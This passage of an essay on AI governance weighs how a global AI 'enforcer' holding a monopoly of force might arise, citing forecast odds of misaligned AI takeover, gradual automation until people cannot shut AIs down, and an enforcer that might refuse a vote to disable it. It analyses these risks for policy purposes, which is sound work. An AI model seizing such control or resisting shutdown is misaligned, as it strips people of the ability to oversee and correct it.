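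The procedure for disabling the enforcer is the weakest part of the design. Matolcsi would require all the major powers to agree. This stops one reckless government from releasing everyone from the code, but a government that had captured the enforcer would vote no. For the pause on AI, he suggests a different rule, under which people would resume building smarter AI after 100 years, and send out the first colonising ship after 200, unless 80% of the population voted against it. If a similar rule applied to the enforcer, a captor would need to win over or intimidate 80% of the world's population to keep it running.

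Any such vote also depends on the enforcer accepting the result. Missiles don't require its cooperation, but people can rely on them only if the enforcer is still weak enough to beat.

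## Whether one would be built, and by what route

Dividing control of an enforcer helps only if governments can design one together, but an enforcer could arise in other ways. One country could win a war fought with AI and then police everyone else. Or governments could automate defence, policing and treaty monitoring piece by piece until nobody could resist the combined system, even though nobody had set out to build it.

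### Five plans and their odds

*AI 2040* recommends a deal called Plan A. The AI Futures Project contrasts it with four other ways the United States could respond to superintelligence. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives the range of odds that five of the scenario's authors put on most of them. The last column comes from estimates by one author, Eli Lifland.

| Plan | What happens | Authors' odds | Chance that a misaligned AI takes over |
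|---|---|---|---|
| S | Countries halt the most advanced AI work for at least a few years | No separate figure | No figure |
| A | The United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and open research | 3–15% | 28% |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 60% |
| C+ | As in C, but domestic regulation buys more time | 8–25% | 55% |
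| D | Companies race at close to full speed | 25–50% | 75% |

Matolcsi reports the group's odds as 40% for Plan B or C and 30% for Plan D. The 30% is within the authors' range. The 40% is about right if it includes C+, since the midpoints of the ranges for B, C and C+ add up to 43%, but B and C alone total at most 35%. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) gives 5–20% for Plan A, perhaps because that figure also covers "something like it".

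Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise estimates. Multiplying each plan's chance of an AI takeover by the midpoint of that plan's odds, then adding the results, gives an overall chance of about 54%. If his estimates are right, the most likely holder of a monopoly of force is an AI that nobody meant to put in charge.

The group then shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development, a company will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They don't say how this changes the plans' odds. But the governments in *AI 2040* don't make their deal until 2029, and Lifland's comparison assumes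 that each plan starts early that year. If the new forecast is right, Plan A as written starts too late, which probably lowers its odds, although faster progress could also frighten governments into acting sooner.

### By consent

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, thinks governments have reasons to limit AI that they never had with nuclear weapons. A country's own bombs are extremely unlikely to go off by accident, but he thinks that under current conditions its AIs are more likely than not to turn on it. And a president couldn't use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be very useful for that. So a legislature or an army might want a treaty partly as protection against its own leader, though the leader might see the chance to become dictator as a reason to refuse.

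Kokotajlo also told Lawfare in August 2026 that he partly regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happens until China agrees. He now thinks regulating AI at home first would make a deal more likely. Much Chinese progress builds on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. He was encouraged that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI down, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

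A country can feasibly be the first to slow down research, but being the first to give up weapons is much harder, and a shared enforcer requires both. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while the others check, with no single global regulator. Countries hand over dangerous weapons only at the end. The planners give the deal about an even chance of surviving its first ten years, which puts the chance that governments adopt it and it lasts that long at roughly 2–8%. Governments would then still have to agree on the handover.

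Countries can also consent under pressure. In Plan B's story, the American president promises other countries access to the best AI if they join a coalition, and says that those who stay out "will become our adversaries". When the other countries ask how they can check that the United States is keeping the rules, they get no satisfying answer. China might see such a coalition as conquest even if most of the world's countries joined it.

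A deal avoids the objections about distrust and war only if it includes every power strong enough to fight over the system. Such a deal has an advantage over the other routes, because its members can inspect the machines and argue about the code while they are still able to leave. The danger of misuse remains, but they have had a chance to reduce it.

Plan S would avoid the handover for a long time. In a discussion of its own scenario, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. Matolcsi also prefers an early pause, but he still expects one dominant power eventually, because the pause might break down or an ordinary war might leave one country dominant. His hopeful alternative is that the great powers become as friendly as France and Germany are today. Those two countries are at peace even though both have armies and could fight. If the whole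 world became like that, there would be peace without a monopoly of force, and much less need for an enforcer.

### By victory

The winner of a war could build an enforcement system without anyone else's agreement, and would have an obvious reason to do so, which is to prevent a second war. Matolcsi expects Plans B and C to end this way because he doubts that hostile countries could race to the limits of intelligence without one of them gaining an overwhelming lead. He says the AI Futures Project's own stories for both plans end in war, which slightly overstates what happens in them. According to Hamamoto, the story for Plan B leaves the president in 2031 under pressure to choose between escalating towards war and handing power to AIs. Plan C leads into the *AI 2027* ending in which China has a bloodless coup.

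War might not produce an enforcer either. Matolcsi lists several other outcomes. The fighting could destroy both sides' ability to develop AI, or frighten both into stopping. One side could win but be unwilling to impose permanent rule, and the race would resume. Or the United States could defeat China and still face Russia's nuclear arsenal.

A quick victory also depends on a long lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies soon train an AI that can replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training methods and perhaps the model itself. That would make a decisive win less likely and increase the chance of a close race, which would bring a temptation to strike.

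Some people want to race for protective reasons. In *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), Alexander (2026) defends keeping this option open in case attempts at a global pause fail. Under this plan, companies that take the danger seriously would pause together for as long as their lead lasted, use the time for safety research on very advanced AI, and release a superintelligence just before their less careful competitors could. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) replies that in practice this plan amounts to an open bid for dominance. In both cases, people who think they are the good side hurry to build powerful AI before the bad side does.

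Even a well-meant race can give the Chinese government a reason to attack, because it would see the same chips and speed under either plan. The two plans differ in what happens after the race, since a careful winner might share power.

The winner might not be a government. The AI Futures Project warns that if companies align their AIs, a tiny group, or even one person, could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would offer them options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. A reader of the project's announcement thought it more likely that the US government would take over the companies, as the Defense Production Act might allow. The government would then hold the same undivided power.

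Matolcsi hopes that a victor would let other countries keep their sovereignty, as the United States did with Japan after the Second World War. But when the occupation of Japan ended in 1952, the United States wanted allies against the Soviet Union and China. A country that had disarmed everybody would not need allies, so its generosity would depend entirely on its leaders. Nearly all the objections therefore apply to a system imposed by a victor. Rivals would have strong reason to fight before one country won, and nobody could check the winner afterwards.

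### By accumulation

A country under constant cyberattack might let software respond by itself because people are too slow. It might then do the same with its air defences, border patrols and police, and later with the monitors that check compliance with an AI treaty. Each step could be a sensible answer to a real problem. After enough steps, the people who used to do the work would have left or forgotten how to do it.

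Something like this happens even in *AI 2040*, a scenario that is meant to go well. In the last chapter, as Hamamoto describes it, people gradually hand over institutions and equipment until they could no longer shut the AIs down. By then the AIs have earned a good deal of trust. In a less careful world, governments could reach the same point without deciding that the AIs deserved trust.

Taking control back gets harder as the number of automated systems grows. Suppose a government automates 12 services, and ten years later each one has a 90% chance of still being runnable by hand. If the chances are independent, the chance that people could take back all 12 is only about 28%. Regular practice without the machines could improve these odds, but it costs money and looks like waste until people need it.

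Automation on its own wouldn't produce a worldwide enforcer. American machines would still face Chinese ones, so the likelier result is two armed blocs whose citizens can't resist their own governments. This would carry much of the danger of misuse without any protection against war. The blocs would merge only if somebody connected their systems or the machines began to cooperate. Either would be easier if the same company had made both systems. Rodriguez and Cox describe the danger that one to three companies could take over most jobs while choosing their AIs' values in secret. If those companies also supplied every country's security forces, much of the work of connecting the systems would already be done.

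This route largely avoids the objections about agreement and war. Nobody has to sign a treaty, and rivals might never see a single step alarming enough to justify an attack. But the objection about misuse applies even more strongly here than to a negotiated enforcer. Whoever controlled the software updates could end up controlling nearly everything. Nobody would have written a code listing what the machines must refuse to do, and nobody would have inspected the whole system before it was armed, because its parts would have become one system only at the end.

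Nobody has estimated how likely this route is. It seems the easiest to follow by mistake, at least up to the point where the two armed blocs form, because governments would only have to keep choosing convenience and speed.

### Is some monopoly of force coming anyway?

Matolcsi expects such a system because he thinks the alternative is possible but unlikely. If nobody ever gained a monopoly of force, hostile powers would have to stay armed against each other forever, carrying their weapons into space and building better and better AI. For that to last, either no power could ever get far enough ahead to disarm the others, or every power that did would have to choose not to disarm them.

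The political scientist Alexander Wendt reached a similar conclusion in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), though his argument does not depend on AI. He argued that two pressures push states together. As weapons become more destructive, living without a common power becomes more dangerous. People and groups also want to be recognised as equals and will fight those who refuse. Wendt thought these pressures would lead states to accept common rules, then to defend one another against any attacker, and finally to form a world state with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. He guessed that this might take one or two centuries. Another political scientist, Vaughn Shannon, objected that leaders could choose to stop at any stage.

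Wendt's theory predicts a legitimate world state. He thought a world empire would be unstable because its subjects would go on struggling for recognition until it fell or reformed. That argument holds only if the subjects have some chance of winning, and an autonomous enforcer would take that chance away. So even if Wendt is right about where history has been heading, his reason for expecting a legitimate world state doesn't apply to one that machines defend.

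The historical trend toward fewer states is also weaker evidence than it looks. Matolcsi notes that the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states at the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and that about seven states now cover the same territory, nearly all of them in the European Union and NATO. Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. If each number kept shrinking at its past proportional rate, the German lands would be down to one state in about 200 years, but the world would take about 2,000. The trend can also reverse. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding and now has 193, mainly because empires broke up. NATO's members also still have their own armies, so an alliance of many states is not yet a monopoly of force.

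The AI researcher Richard Ngo suspects that a single dominant power seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. One agency stopping every dangerous project is easier to picture than the thousands of laws, rivalries and habits that might stop them without it. Matolcsi's argument is somewhat open to this suspicion because it relies on the alternative seeming implausible. But Ngo's point only explains why people might expect a monopoly even if they were wrong, and doesn't show that they are wrong.

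A commenter on one of Ngo's essays noted that systems with many competing powers have lasted a long time, among both states and plankton. Many plankton species live on the same few nutrients in the same water, although simple theories of competition predict that the best competitor will eliminate the rest. A common explanation is that conditions change before any species can do so. States may have survived for similar reasons, as new weapons and alliances repeatedly took away the leading state's advantage.

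Whether one power eventually wins for good depends on how often a divided world falls under one power and how often that power breaks up. Suppose the first has a 20% chance of happening per century and the second a 40% chance. The world would then be under one power about a third of the time. If that power never broke up, there would be only about a 1% chance that the world was still divided after 2,000 years. Every past empire has ended, so history gives little support to the idea of a final winner. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument about AGI matters more here than any count of states, because it gives a reason why the next dominant power might be permanent.

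A future monopoly of force is plausible if AI can make dominance permanent, but it isn't inevitable. Believing it's inevitable could make it more likely, because a government that thinks somebody will rule everyone has a strong reason to make sure it is the one that rules.

### Who would want a system they couldn't change?

Permanent enforcement could arise by the accumulation route without anyone agreeing to it, but people do sometimes ask for rules that can't be changed, usually because they are about to lose power or are afraid of what they might do later. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, which protected small states as they joined a union with larger ones. West Germany's 1949 constitution barred amendments that would weaken its protection of human dignity or the federal system, because its drafters had seen the harm a majority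 could do.

A country giving up its weapons would be in a position much like that of those small states. It would want its own guarantees to be permanent, even if it wanted everything else to stay open to change. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long code than against a few protections.

Space settlement makes a permanent system more likely, because the people choosing it would mostly not live under it. Governments on Earth could send an enforcer with every group of settlers while staying free of it themselves, and the settlers' descendants would have no say.

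Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, commented that he expected AI monitors to travel with the settlers, and Finnveden found the idea encouraging. Nearly every government would have a motive to send monitors, since it would want to stop a colony that could destroy everyone. But a single group that left early without monitors could start a line of unsupervised colonies.

### Before the first ships leave

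Stone describes expansion to other stars as potentially self-propagating, since each colony can found others. The number of parties that must agree to an enforcer could grow very quickly. If each of today's nine nuclear powers had an independent 95% chance of accepting one, the chance that all nine would accept is about 63%. With 100 independent colonies at the same odds, it would be 0.6%, and with 1,000 it would be practically zero. Real decisions wouldn't be independent, and a shared fear could lead many colonies to accept at once, but distance would make it hard to negotiate at all.

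If the colonies refused an enforcer, it would have to catch up with them before it could police them. Suppose the frontier of settlement moves outward at half the speed of light, and Earth sends enforcers at 60% of the speed of light 50 years after the first ship leaves. They reach the frontier 300 years after that first departure, 150 light-years from Earth, a range that includes tens of thousands of stars. If the settlers travel as fast as the enforcers, the enforcers never reach the frontier. Any colonies they reach will have had time to build defences.

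Subduing independent colonies would also be a war of conquest, which most proposed codes forbid. Every objection about rivals would apply again, with many more rivals. Sending an enforcer with the first settlers would avoid that war, but not the earlier fight over what its code should say. A country that had won a war on Earth could put its own code on every probe. The colonies would then be bound by that code even if the country later reformed, unless the code included a way to change it.

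Getting the order right requires only that nobody leaves the solar system before people have decided whether to send an enforcer, so nobody has to build one soon. The ban on interstellar travel that Stone proposed would be a much smaller project than an enforcer, because it would have to hold only within the solar system, where messages take hours instead of centuries and ordinary governments can still inspect launch sites. It could also end once people had decided, so a mistake would cause a delay rather than ruin the whole future. But it would have to bind every country and company able to launch a probe, and their number will grow as AI makes spacecraft cheaper to design and build.
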